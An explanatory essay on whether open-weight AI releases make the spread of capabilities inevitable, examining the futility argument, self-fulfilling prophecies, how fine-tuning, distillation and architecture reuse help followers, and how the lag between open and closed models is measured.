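# Do open AI releases make the spread of AI capabilities inevitable?

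## What does it mean to say that "AI will spread anyway" is self-fulfilling?

In an open-weight release, a developer publishes an AI model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds to an input. Anyone with enough computing power can then download, run and alter the model, for cyberattacks as well as for harmless purposes, as Webster points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026). A closed model stays on its developer's servers. Customers send it requests over the internet, and the developer can refuse a request or close an account. Most frontier models, the most capable at a given time, are closed and come from American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), publish many of the strongest open-weight models.

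Diffusion is the spread of a capability from its first developer to many others. The lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in any model and its appearance in an open-weight one. Developers who are behind can save work by fine-tuning or distillation. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further for a new purpose, such as answering medical questions in Japanese. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Fine-tuning normally requires access to the weights, but a follower can distil a closed model by sending it many questions and training on the answers.

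### The futility claim

The futility claim holds that keeping a model back (by delaying the release, keeping the weights closed or limiting access) is pointless because the capabilities will spread anyway. People who defend open releases also argue that users control what they run, outsiders can inspect the model, and competition keeps prices low, but the futility claim does not depend on a release being good.

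Krikorian (2026), in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, makes the "AI will spread anyway" argument bluntly. He is chief technology officer of Mozilla, which signed a July 2026 industry letter defending open weights, and he was answering Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Three years earlier, Amodei had warned Congress that advanced open-source AI was on a dangerous path because nobody can monitor abuse of a published model or revoke access to it. Krikorian replied that a lab can revoke access only for its own customers, and the people Amodei feared were never customers. He added that the labs publishing near-frontier weights "mostly sit outside Washington's reach anyway". Two million open models are already on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and many run on a laptop.

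In its strongest form, the claim is that a developer who withholds its weights changes who supplies an AI capability but has little effect on who has it. Several developers publish weights close to the frontier, no single company or government has authority over all of them, and nobody can recall weights once strangers have copied them. People who want an open model will use whichever one they can get. As a columnist wrote in Townhall's *America Won't Win the AI Race by Closing Itself Off* (2026), if American companies offer nothing competitive, "users around the world will not wait". Withholding weights may even leave law-abiding people worse off, because criminals would still have open models and defenders might not. According to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 blog essay *Open Questions On Open Weights*, supporters summarize this with the slogan "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI".

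Much of Krikorian's evidence concerns models that are already public. The two million models on Hugging Face show that nobody can undo past releases, but they do not show that the next, more capable model would appear if its developer kept it closed. The claim that AI will spread "anyway" also leaves out when. A capability that will reach the public in three months whatever a developer does calls for a different decision than one that will take five years.

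The economist Albert Hirschman described this kind of argument in *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), where he found the same three objections recurring across two hundred years of opposition to social and political reform. As *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (Sunstein, 2022) summarises them, the perversity thesis holds that a reform will worsen the problem it is meant to solve, the jeopardy thesis that it will endanger something people already value, and the futility thesis that it will fail to "make a dent". The Townhall column makes all three arguments. It claims that foreign competitors will not slow down just because Washington does (futility), that sweeping restrictions could weaken the defences policymakers want to strengthen (perversity), and that they would damage the free exchange of discoveries that gave America its lead (jeopardy).

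The opponents of reform whom Hirschman studied mostly argued that it would leave society unchanged underneath. Defenders of open weights argue that a change will go on regardless, which is closer to Sunstein's climate policy example, the claim that one nation's emissions cuts will do no good. Because people make such arguments almost routinely in very different situations, Hirschman wanted to establish a presumption that they are often faulty, though he did not think they were always wrong. Sunstein would rather test them. In his own field, "nudges" (reminders, default options and other devices that steer people without forbidding anything), some interventions had no measurable effect and others, especially changes of default, had a massive one. Researchers had to measure the effects to find out which nudges the futility thesis was right about.

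Sunstein also suspects that people accept futility theses because they would like them to be true. That suspicion applies to companies whose business depends on open models. Krikorian makes a similar point about the closed labs, writing that they made their loudest safety arguments around the time that models became cheap.

### How a belief can make itself true

Hirschman asked whether futility claims are correct. The sociologist Robert Merton had earlier asked how an incorrect claim can become correct. Merton's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) describes the fictional Last National Bank, which is flourishing in 1932 when a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Some depositors believe the rumour and withdraw their money, the lengthening queues alarm others, and the bank fails because no bank can pay all its depositors at once. Merton defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a "false definition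 of the situation evoking a new behavior" that then "makes the originally false conception come true". He notes that predictions about Halley's comet don't affect its orbit, whereas predictions about a bank can affect the bank.

Another of Merton's examples is closer to the AI case. Representatives of two nations believe that war between them is inevitable. Each side answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, their stockpiles grow, and the expectation helps to bring about the war. Whoever predicted the war can then cite events as proof of having been right all along, which Merton calls a reign of error. For the same reason, a long record of open releases does not by itself show that someone who called them unstoppable was right.

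In a footnote, Merton mentions the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour in a way that makes the prediction fail. Warnings that the spread of AI can't be stopped could work this way too. A government that believed them might be frightened into controls it would not otherwise have imposed.

Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, turns Merton's idea into a stricter test. A person's belief must lead them to act in a way that makes it true, and the outcome must have been different if they had believed something else. Biggs uses this counterfactual to separate beliefs that cause outcomes from rationalisations. Merton had written that white Americans denied black Americans decent schooling because they thought them less able. Biggs asks whether a change in that belief alone would have led white Americans to pay for equal schools. If hatred and fear were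 the real motives, it would not have, and the belief did not cause the outcome. The same doubt applies to a company that says its model would have spread anyway, because it may have decided to publish for commercial reasons and adopted the justification later.

Biggs adds the condition that at least some of the people involved misunderstand what is going on. British drivers keep to the left because other British drivers do, and they know it, so he counts this as a convention rather than a self-fulfilling prophecy. AI developers may fall on either side of this distinction. A company that publishes weights because it expects its rivals to publish, and knows that they reason about it in the same way, understands the race it is in. A company that thinks of diffusion as a natural process, to which its own releases add nothing, makes the same mistake as Merton's depositors. In both cases belief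 changes the outcome, which is enough for the looser everyday sense of "self-fulfilling".

The history of bank runs also suggests that a belief can start a real loop while the final outcome still depends mostly on conditions that existed before anyone held the belief. Biggs reviews economic historians' studies of American bank records, which found that runs did force banks to suspend withdrawals. In the 1920s some states had deposit insurance, which removes a depositor's reason to hurry, and it halved the number of suspensions that regulators attributed to runs, although these were a small share of all suspensions. But there is little evidence that runs often destroyed solvent banks. Even in the Chicago panic of 1932, the setting of Merton's parable, the banks that failed had been in different condition from the survivors beforehand.

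### Three explanations for the same releases

Open-weight models keep appearing, and there are three different explanations for this that people often run together.

A capability may reach the public at about the same time whatever any one developer or government does, because the main ideas are public, computing is getting cheaper and many teams are working on the same problems. If someone had cancelled a given release, another would soon have taken its place. If this explanation is right, the claim that AI will spread anyway is true, and believing it has no effect on the spread.

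Diffusion may be self-reinforcing, with each release making the next one easier or more likely, whatever anyone believes. Other developers fine-tune the published model and save months of work, or a competitor loses customers to it and publishes its own. Cancelling an early release would then have delayed or weakened later ones. The futility claim could have been false three years ago and be true today because of the releases made in between.

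The claim that AI will spread anyway may be self-fulfilling, meaning that developers publish, and officials let them, because they think holding back is useless, and that some of them would have acted differently if they had thought otherwise. Testing this would require changing the belief while keeping the technology and the money the same, then seeing whether there were fewer releases.

The spread of AI can be both self-reinforcing and self-fulfilling. In a bank run, each withdrawal reduces the bank's cash and also frightens other depositors. An open release could likewise give a follower better tools and persuade a rival that restraint is pointless. But the explanations call for different responses. If the spread is unconditional, holding back achieves little, and effort is better spent on preparing defences. If it is self-reinforcing, a release does more harm than its own users cause,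 because it also speeds up further spread. If it is self-fulfilling, a change in belief could slow it. Merton thought such cycles break when people abandon the belief that started them, though he doubted that education and propaganda would be enough to achieve this. Deposit insurance reduced bank runs by changing what depositors stood to lose, which suggests that rules and incentives can sometimes work where persuasion does not.

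A critic who shows that the futility claim is self-fulfilling has shown that people had a choice, but still has to argue that they chose badly. Merton's main examples of self-fulfilling beliefs are harmful, but Biggs's include patients whose pain eases because they think they have received morphine and pupils who do better because a teacher expects more of them. Someone who values open models can likewise accept that the claim is self-fulfilling and welcome the result. The Townhall column describes how, after a cyberattack, Hugging Face's security team had to process more than 17,000 attacker events. A closed model refused to do it, and the team used an open model to reconstruct the intrusion within hours. The Astral Codex Ten essay counts it as a benefit that users can own an open model, and weighs this against the help that such a model could give to hackers and terrorists.

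### Four links

The argument that the futility claim helps to make itself true is a chain of four steps, and each can fail separately.

The self-fulfilling process starts when an open release helps followers. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* gives three examples from Asia. Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan's largest model at its launch in March 2026, was built on DeepSeek V3, according to its configuration files. A model by the Japanese lab Abeja and Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, were both built on Qwen. These cases show that releases spread the ability to offer a strong local model, but not that anyone used one to build something stronger than the original. The Astral Codex Ten essay similarly notes that people with open weights can use a model "but not improve upon it". Evidence that followers reached a given level sooner or at lower cost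 than comparable developers without the weights would confirm the link between releases and followers' progress. The link would be weak if adapted models never did better than the originals, or if developers who started from scratch reached the same level just as fast.

In the next step of the loop, followers catch up sooner. Sources disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. The Townhall column cites research from Georgia Tech in which open models needed about 13 weeks to close the remaining gap with closed ones, down from 27 weeks a year earlier. The Astral Codex Ten essay gives a gap of about six months that has held for several years. A shrinking lag would be consistent with the loop but wouldn't prove it, because followers can also catch up by distilling closed models, which requires no open release. A steady lag wouldn't refute the loop either. If leaders learn from open models as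 quickly as followers do, both move faster and the gap stays the same, but every capability still reaches the public earlier than it otherwise would have. The best evidence would come from comparing fields of work where strong open models appeared early with fields where they appeared late.

A stronger open model also raises the baseline, which is what people could already do without the model being assessed. A developer who counts only a new model's marginal risk, the danger it adds to that baseline, will have less reason to hold back after a rival's release. Companies that relaxed a restriction and gave a rival's model as the reason would be evidence for this link. Some companies have stayed closed as strong open models accumulated, which is evidence against it. In *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, proposes that American labs publish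 capable models on a regular schedule, partly because Chinese releases are strong. But it also reports that the leading labs do not open even their older models, partly because they fear distillation. The pressure it describes is also commercial, so a lab could give in to it without changing its view of the risk.

Finally, people who could have acted otherwise must hear the claim, believe it and act on it. Some of them clearly have a choice. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (Thorbecke) reads a Chinese proposal for new export controls as a sign that Beijing could shut off the outflow of open models, though it is not doing so now. Webster finds the Chinese leadership undecided, since Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing in a July 2026 speech but also for security and controllability. In the United States, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*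 (Khawam, 2026) accepts that developers lose control of published weights but still sees a use for export controls at the right chokepoints. If officials in either country abandon such measures because they think them useless, and the measures would have worked, their belief in the claim will have helped make it true.

Evidence that belief in inevitable diffusion weakens restraint would be a record of a decision that depended on the belief, or an experiment in which people who heard that diffusion was inevitable became less willing to support restraint. Evidence that developers had another sufficient motive for release would count against it. Biggs explains bank runs partly by unequal losses, since a depositor who withdraws needlessly loses little and one who waits wrongly loses everything. A developer may face a similar imbalance, because rivals take its users while it waits and most of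 the harm from a needless release falls on other people. Chinese labs have a further reason to publish, because under American export controls, open weights let their models go abroad without an export licence, as the Homeland Security Newswire article explains. A lab with that motive would publish even if all its staff thought that diffusion could be stopped.

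## How does an open release help others build the next model?

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, use it to train another model, or copy its design and the software around it. Each of these saves them money, but a release makes a stronger successor more likely only if they can surpass the model they started from. The three approaches differ considerably in how well they allow this.

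### Starting from someone else's weights

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and learns to predict which token comes next. In post-training, the developer teaches it to follow instructions, write code or reason at length. The developer can use example answers or reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. Pretraining has traditionally taken most of the computing, and a developer who starts from published weights can skip it.

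The size of the saving became clear in early 2023. In February, Meta offered a family of models called LLaMA to researchers who applied for access, and about a week later someone posted the weights on a file-sharing network. *LLaMA* (Touvron et al., 2023) reports that pretraining the smallest version took 82,432 chip-hours on A100s, which Nvidia makes for AI work. In March, a Stanford group fine-tuned that version into Alpaca, a model that followed instructions. *Alpaca* (Taori et al., 2023) reports that the fine-tuning took three hours on eight A100s and cost less than $100. That is 24 chip-hours, about 1/3,400 of the computing Meta had used. Alpaca gave a university team something close to what OpenAI was already selling, but it drew on a closed model as well as an open one, because the group had used an OpenAI model to generate its 52,000 training examples for under $500.

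Pretraining has become more expensive since then. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts V3's final training run at about 2.8 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million at rental prices, excluding earlier research and trial runs. Rakuten avoided that kind of expense by building its Japanese model on V3.

Cursor, an American company that sells a coding assistant, made a more ambitious attempt to improve a downloaded model. According to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor tested possible base models on their knowledge of code and their ability to keep track of a program's state, and chose Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters. Its engineers continued the model's pretraining on a large body of text, mostly code. They then ran reinforcement learning on coding tasks inside a copy of Cursor's own product, so that the model trained with the tools it would have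 in use. Before committing to this method, Cursor tried three amounts of extra pretraining on a much smaller Qwen model, also open, and found that extra pretraining improved the results of later reinforcement learning.

The table gives the share of tasks that Composer 2 and some other models solved. CursorBench is a private test that Cursor assembled from its own engineers' work. SWE-bench Multilingual is a public test of repairing software, and Terminal-Bench is a public test of working through a command line.

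| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (the open base) | 36.0% | 65.1% | 47.3% |
| Composer 1.5 (Cursor's previous model) | 44.2% | 65.9% | 47.9% |
| Composer 2 | 61.3% | 73.7% | 61.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, closed) | 58.2% | 75.8% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI, closed) | 63.9% | 76.8% | 66.5% |

Composer 2 beat its base, Kimi K2.5, on every test and came close to the best closed models of the time, though GPT-5.4 stayed ahead on all three. Cursor ran nearly all of these tests itself, and Composer 2's largest gain came on the test that most resembles its training. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Moonshot had reported 73.0% for Kimi K2.5 in its own setup, and Composer 2's lead over that score would be less than a point. Composer 1.5 also did better on CursorBench than Kimi K2.5 did before Cursor had worked on it. Much of what made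 Composer 2 good at Cursor's tasks came from Cursor's data and training, and Moonshot supplied a foundation far larger than what Cursor had to build itself.

Cursor may not have needed an open model to build Composer 2. When reports spread that Composer 2 rested on Kimi K2.5, Moonshot confirmed it in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog. The statement added that Cursor used the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an "authorized commercial partnership". Two companies can make such a deal over a closed model too. Published weights do let a customer test the model thoroughly before negotiating, and they leave the customer less exposed if the partnership ends.

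Cursor kept the same Moonshot checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) for its next version. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes the improvement to more training, harder practice environments and new methods, including 25 times as many synthetic tasks. Composer 2.5 ranked third on a coding index run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Open weights had helped Cursor go from making a coding assistant to making a model near the frontier in coding, but for the next step it chose to train a significantly larger model from scratch. *Introducing Composer 2.5* said that Cursor was doing this with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, using ten times as much computing in total. SpaceX has since bought Cursor for $60 billion, as Engadget's *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor* reported, and the first model the two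 built together was Grok 4.5.

### Learning from an open teacher

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. If the teacher's weights are open, developers can train the student more efficiently than they could with the teacher's answers alone.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token and then picks one. Asked for the capital of Australia, it might give "Canberra" 90%, "Sydney" 7% and "Melbourne" 2%. A customer using a closed model through its API, the interface programs use to send it requests, often sees only the token it picked, while someone with the weights can see all the probabilities at every position in a text, including how likely the model is to give each wrong answer.

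*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* expresses the two situations as two training objectives. With text alone, as *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) sets it out, the follower can only do "hard" distillation:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \mu(\cdot \mid x)}\left[-\log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is an answer sampled from the teacher $\mu$, and $\pi$ is the student. Training adjusts the student until it gives the teacher's answers a high probability. With the teacher's full probabilities, the follower can do "soft" distillation:

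$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d(s)}\; D\big(\pi_T(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

Here $s$ is an unfinished text, $\pi_T$ is the teacher, and $D$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, usually by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The forward version multiplies the teacher's probability for each possible next token by the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's, then sums the results.

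When the unfinished texts all come from the teacher's own writing, the same student minimizes both objectives. The average penalty in the hard version equals the forward divergence plus a quantity that depends only on the teacher, which training the student can't change. A follower with only text is therefore training towards the same student, but has noisier information about the teacher and so needs more examples.

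The larger advantage of open weights is that the follower can choose the text on which the student learns from the teacher. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer, the teacher scores each token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. This corrects the student on its own unfinished, partly mistaken work, which rarely appears among the teacher's answers. Many closed APIs don't expose the probabilities this requires. With the weights, the follower can also run the teacher on its own machines, where nobody can limit requests, notice a suspicious pattern or close the account. Those machines are expensive for a teacher with hundreds of billions of parameters.

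When Alibaba's Qwen team trained small versions of its Qwen3 model, on-policy distillation took about a tenth of the chip time of reinforcement learning and produced better results. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), distillation took 1,800 chip-hours and the small model scored 74.4% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school pupils. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 chip-hours and the score was 67.6%. The guide attributes the difference to the amount of feedback, since reinforcement learning gives one number for a whole answer and distillation gives a signal for every token. An answer may run to thousands of tokens, but most of them are easy to predict and carry little information, which may be why distillation reduced the compute tenfold rather than a thousandfold.

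The Qwen team first used the method in-house, with its own models as both teacher and student. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* then showed that an outsider could do the same. The American company used the open Qwen3-32B to teach the smaller Qwen3-8B, and matched Qwen3's performance on reasoning tests for a fraction of what reinforcement learning would have cost. The comparison leaves out the cost of training the teacher, which Alibaba had already paid. Maginative's *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models* notes that it is unclear how the method would work with a proprietary teacher or one that is too expensive to query, which matters for developers following closed labs.

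The method has since been added to a free, open training program, as LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) announced in July 2026. In a test on a single machine with eight chips, a Qwen3.5 model learned a teacher model's more concise style of reasoning without losing performance. The training used no task-specific reward.

The best-known open teacher is DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 writes out its reasoning in full, whereas OpenAI kept the raw reasoning of its comparable o1 model from users, and R1's licence lets anyone train other models on its output. For the same release, DeepSeek prepared about 800,000 examples with R1 and used them to fine-tune six smaller versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. This was hard distillation, which trains on text alone. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model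 trained this way scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 79.8% for R1 itself. The same base model reached only 47.0% after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning without a teacher.

That ordering is typical of distillation from a stronger model. The student becomes far more capable than it would on the same budget without a teacher, but ends up somewhat below the teacher. Frontier teams also use distillation to create new capabilities, but they build the teachers themselves. *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that NVIDIA trained its flagship Nemotron 3 Ultra with more than ten specialised teachers, which could give one student a combination of skills that no single teacher has. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 without a second model as teacher. When the model had made a mistake, engineers inserted a short hint at that point. For example, if it had called a tool that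 didn't exist, the hint listed the available tools. The model with the hint then served as teacher for the same model without it. Cursor could do this to Kimi K2.5 because it controlled the weights, which a customer who receives only a closed model's text does not.

### Copying the design

Anyone who runs a model on their own machines has to know how its parts fit together, so an open-weight release also publishes the model's architecture, even if the developer writes no paper about it. Moonshot's Kimi K2, the predecessor of K2.5, is the best-documented case of one company adopting another's architecture.

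Moonshot adopted two parts of DeepSeek-V3's design for K2, which it released in July 2025. The first is a mixture-of-experts structure, which contains many sub-networks, or "experts", but uses only a few for each token. This reduces the computation needed to run a very large model. The second is multi-head latent attention, which saves memory by storing a compressed record of the text so far. According to *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot raised the number of experts from 256 to 384, halved the number of attention heads (the components that look back over earlier text) from 128 to 64, and increased the total size from 671 billion parameters to just over a trillion.

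Moonshot then pretrained K2 from scratch on 15.5 trillion tokens, using its own improved version of an existing optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights during training). DeepSeek's release saved Moonshot design work and the risk of a failed full-scale experiment, but Moonshot still needed the data and the chips. Training from scratch also allowed Moonshot to improve on DeepSeek's model. By Moonshot's own figures, K2 solved 65.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, against 38.8% for the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3. Claude Opus 4, a leading closed model of the time, scored 72.5%.

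The models' similar designs also saved work on serving software, the programs that run a finished model for its users. Moonshot reused DeepSeek-V3's model code for K2 to save redevelopment effort, according to its instructions for running the model. Cursor also benefited when it built Composer 2 on K2.5. It trained the model with DeepEP, DeepSeek's free library for moving data between experts on different chips, and helped write a fast attention routine for a configuration that engineers call "DeepSeek shapes". That routine is now public, so other developers with similar models can use it. Cursor's report came about fifteen months after the release of DeepSeek-V3.

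The same accumulation has happened in software for ordinary users. Georgi Gerganov started llama.cpp in March 2023 to run LLaMA on a laptop, and it now covers many model families. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) counts nine new Chinese models in the last quarter of 2025 and seven more in the first quarter of 2026. It also reports that model developers mostly leave the long-term work of integration to a small group with a stake in running models locally. Gerganov and his core team joined Hugging Face as employees in February 2026. The software spreads capabilities by helping people use a model soon after its release, but it doesn't make the model stronger.

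Open-weight releases don't reliably spread training recipes. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Alibaba, Xiaomi and Z.ai all adopted on-policy distillation for their models, but they may not have learned it from one another's releases, since academic researchers had already published the idea. Recipes also spread through papers, staff who change jobs and independent rediscovery, and a company could publish a recipe while keeping its weights closed. Openness about recipes has also declined. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79.3% of Hugging Face downloads in 2022 to about 39% in 2025. A developer who gets the weights without the data can continue training the finished model but can't reproduce the original training.

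### What the family trees show

Records of which models were made from which others give a sense of how many people use these routes. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, where uploaders can tag the model theirs came from. One of its examples is IBM's Granite 3.1, which had 146 descendants over five generations. Of the 18 made directly from IBM's model, 13 were quantised copies, which store the weights less precisely so that they fit on smaller machines. The other five were fine-tuned versions, and only two of those had descendants of their own.

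Descendants also tend to become narrower. Laufer and colleagues found that large base models usually support many languages, while their descendants list only one or a few, most often English. Models with the same parent resemble each other more than they resemble the parent, which suggests that developers adapt a given base in similar directions. All of these comparisons are based on tags and descriptions, so they don't measure whether a model performs better than its parent. Still, the pattern looks more like developers adapting models to particular uses than building ever stronger ones.

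The conditions a developer attaches to a release can also disappear as others build on the model. Laufer and colleagues compared licences across roughly 320,000 pairs of parent and derived models. The licence changed in about 15% of the pairs, and tended to become more permissive. Google's Gemma licence, for instance, forbids certain uses and requires people to pass its terms on, but derivatives most often switched to licences without those provisions.

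Most downloaded models are far too small to come near the frontier. Longpre and colleagues analysed 2.2 billion downloads up to August 2025 and found that the average model downloaded in 2025 had about 20 billion parameters, while the median had 406 million. A few well-equipped users raise the average. Groups that mainly repackage other people's models accounted for over 22% of recent downloads.

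Developers also switch quickly to a better base model. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models and counted new models whose uploaders had named one of them as the parent. They excluded models with five or fewer downloads and copies converted for local use. The share of these new derivatives based on Alibaba's Qwen rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Meta's share fell from a peak of 44% in August 2024 to 11%. When Meta's models lost their appeal, developers moved to Alibaba's within about a year, so losing any one supplier might have hurt them less than its popularity suggested. However, they could switch only because another company had released a good alternative. The shares also give a small hobby project the same weight as a model like Composer 2.

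### Who can turn a release into something stronger?

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, claims that people with open weights can't improve on a model because the weights don't come with computing power. In 2016 he was among those who objected to OpenAI's original plan to be open. They expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak, which would have let anyone with a copy become a frontier lab. Since then it has become clear how much depends on computing power.

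Taken literally, his claim is too strong, since Cursor improved on Kimi K2.5 within its speciality. But Cursor needed chips in three regions and a stream of realistic coding tasks to do it. His argument describes the typical downloader well, though it applies less to a competitor that already has the computing power and lacks only some of the knowledge.

Ryan Greenblatt has that competitor in mind in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, which he wrote soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025. He thinks a release is harmful if it gives away substantial algorithmic advances that the most relevant rivals don't yet know. Rivals could read some of these from the architecture and might infer others, such as the mix of training data, from the probabilities the model assigns to different kinds of text. He doesn't consider this harm decisive at present, because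 most AI companies leak their ideas anyway. The two writers can both be right, because architectural knowledge is of little use to someone without chips, but Moonshot, which had them, turned DeepSeek's design into a stronger model.

How much an open release helps advance the frontier therefore depends on who builds on it. Distillation from a stronger open model mostly spreads what the teacher can already do, and fine-tuning by small developers usually adapts existing capabilities to a particular language, task or machine. A company with a large training budget can use the weights or the design to surpass earlier open models, as Moonshot did, or to compete with closed models in one field, as Cursor did. Neither case shows a company using an open release to overtake the best closed models overall.

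A narrow advance can still be dangerous. A commenter on Greenblatt's post suggested that North Korea probably couldn't build a frontier model from scratch but might manage large-scale fine-tuning for weapons development. Closed developers try to keep their models from helping with such work, so a follower's model would only have to give more help than those models are allowed to give, which may be much less than they are capable of giving. The comment includes no evidence that anyone has attempted this.

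Greenblatt also considers models that can do AI research. He expects open weights to become harmful once a model can speed up algorithmic progress considerably, perhaps by half. If such a model were released openly, followers could use it to do research, even on projects unrelated to its architecture. Customers of a closed model could get similar help, but its developer could refuse them or limit their use.

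He also mentions, more speculatively, that open models may slow the biggest AI companies by taking revenue from them, which would leave them with less investment. If that effect were large, a release could help followers catch up while slowing progress at the frontier.

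## Have open releases shortened the lag behind the closed frontier?

On the broadest available measure, the lag between open models and the closed frontier isn't getting shorter. Moonshot and Cursor both built stronger models on other companies' open releases, and if each release gives followers a better starting point, the lag should be shrinking. How much this finding counts against the idea that releases reinforce one another depends on what the lag measures and on how fast the closed models were improving.

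### How researchers measure the lag

Nobody records the date on which a capability first appears, so researchers give models test scores and compare the dates on which closed and open models reached the same score. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, uses the simplest rule. Take an open model's score, find the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as high, and count the time in between. For the best open model available on day $t$, with score $S_t$, the lag is

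$$L(t) = t - T(S_t)$$

where $T(S)$ is the date on which a closed model first scored $S$ or more.

yaroslavvb applied this rule to the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several difficult benchmarks (standard tests). In June 2026, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 and matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. By then Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 60. A lag of 3.4 months means that the open model's level was 3.4 months old. It doesn't tell us how long open developers will need to reach 60.

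Small differences in score can also cause large changes in the lag measured by the simple rule. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one number. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 126.0, and more than a year later the best open model, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, still scored slightly lower, at 125.7. On 23 July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which scored 129.1. The first closed model to score that high, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had come out 33 days before. By the simple rule, a gain of about three points cut the lag from sixteen months to one in a single day.

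Both numbers are right. Open developers needed sixteen months to match GPT-4, and *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which used a separate machine-learning test called WeirdML, also found that Meta took more than a year to match it. But closed models had improved so little in the meantime that a small improvement brought an open model almost level with the best of them.

Epoch uses a more forgiving rule, which makes such jumps less likely. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026), Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson measured the lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. They found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. To test significance, they repeatedly drew random samples from the benchmark results and recalculated every model's score. They counted an open model as having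 caught up with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples.

The average lag was four months, but requiring the open model to score higher outright would have made it six. The four-month figure is therefore best read as a lower estimate.

### What can distort the result

Developers can train a model to do well on a public benchmark without making it equally good at the work the benchmark represents. Epoch warns that open models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers optimise harder for the public ones. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Some of that difference may come from how testers run private benchmarks. To keep their questions secret, they may use outside hosts that promise not to store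 data, and if a host runs the model badly, the model looks weaker than it is.

The measured lag also depends on the subject of the test. On Epoch's benchmark for assembling IKEA furniture from photographs, the best scores rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. Open models were about seven months behind on it, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

Release dates are another problem, because a developer has a capability before its customers do. According to Epoch's table, OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released the version that Epoch tested on 16 April 2025. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B came close to o3's score on 25 July 2025, a little over three months after the release and about seven months after the announcement. Epoch also notes that leading closed labs sometimes don't release their most capable models, for safety or commercial reasons. Its figures can't include those models,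 so the true lag may be longer.

The scales also change. Moonshot's Kimi K2 was 15 points behind GPT-5 in Epoch AI's October 2025 table and 9 points behind in the May 2026 table. Neither model had changed, but Epoch had re-estimated the scores. The revision of about six points was almost as large as the gap Epoch was trying to measure between the best open and closed models.

The choice of index can change the direction of the trend. *How far behind is open-source AI?* acknowledges that its index relies on today's hard tests, so the models of 2023 all score near the bottom and their order is unreliable. *How far do open weights trail the frontier?* responds to a chart based on the same index by recalculating the lag with ECI scores, and gets a noticeably different curve. On the original chart the lag seemed to collapse at the end, as if open models had almost caught up, but the paper suggests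 this might be an artefact of the method.

### The trend so far

Epoch's October 2025 analysis found that open models had lagged by an average of three months, or about 7 ECI points, since January 2023. For the first five months of 2026, the lag was four months, or 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11). Epoch calls the newer gap slightly larger, but the scores have been revised and the second period is short, so a one-month difference is weak evidence that the lag is growing. It is somewhat better evidence that the lag isn't shrinking quickly, since a strong trend would probably be visible despite the noise.

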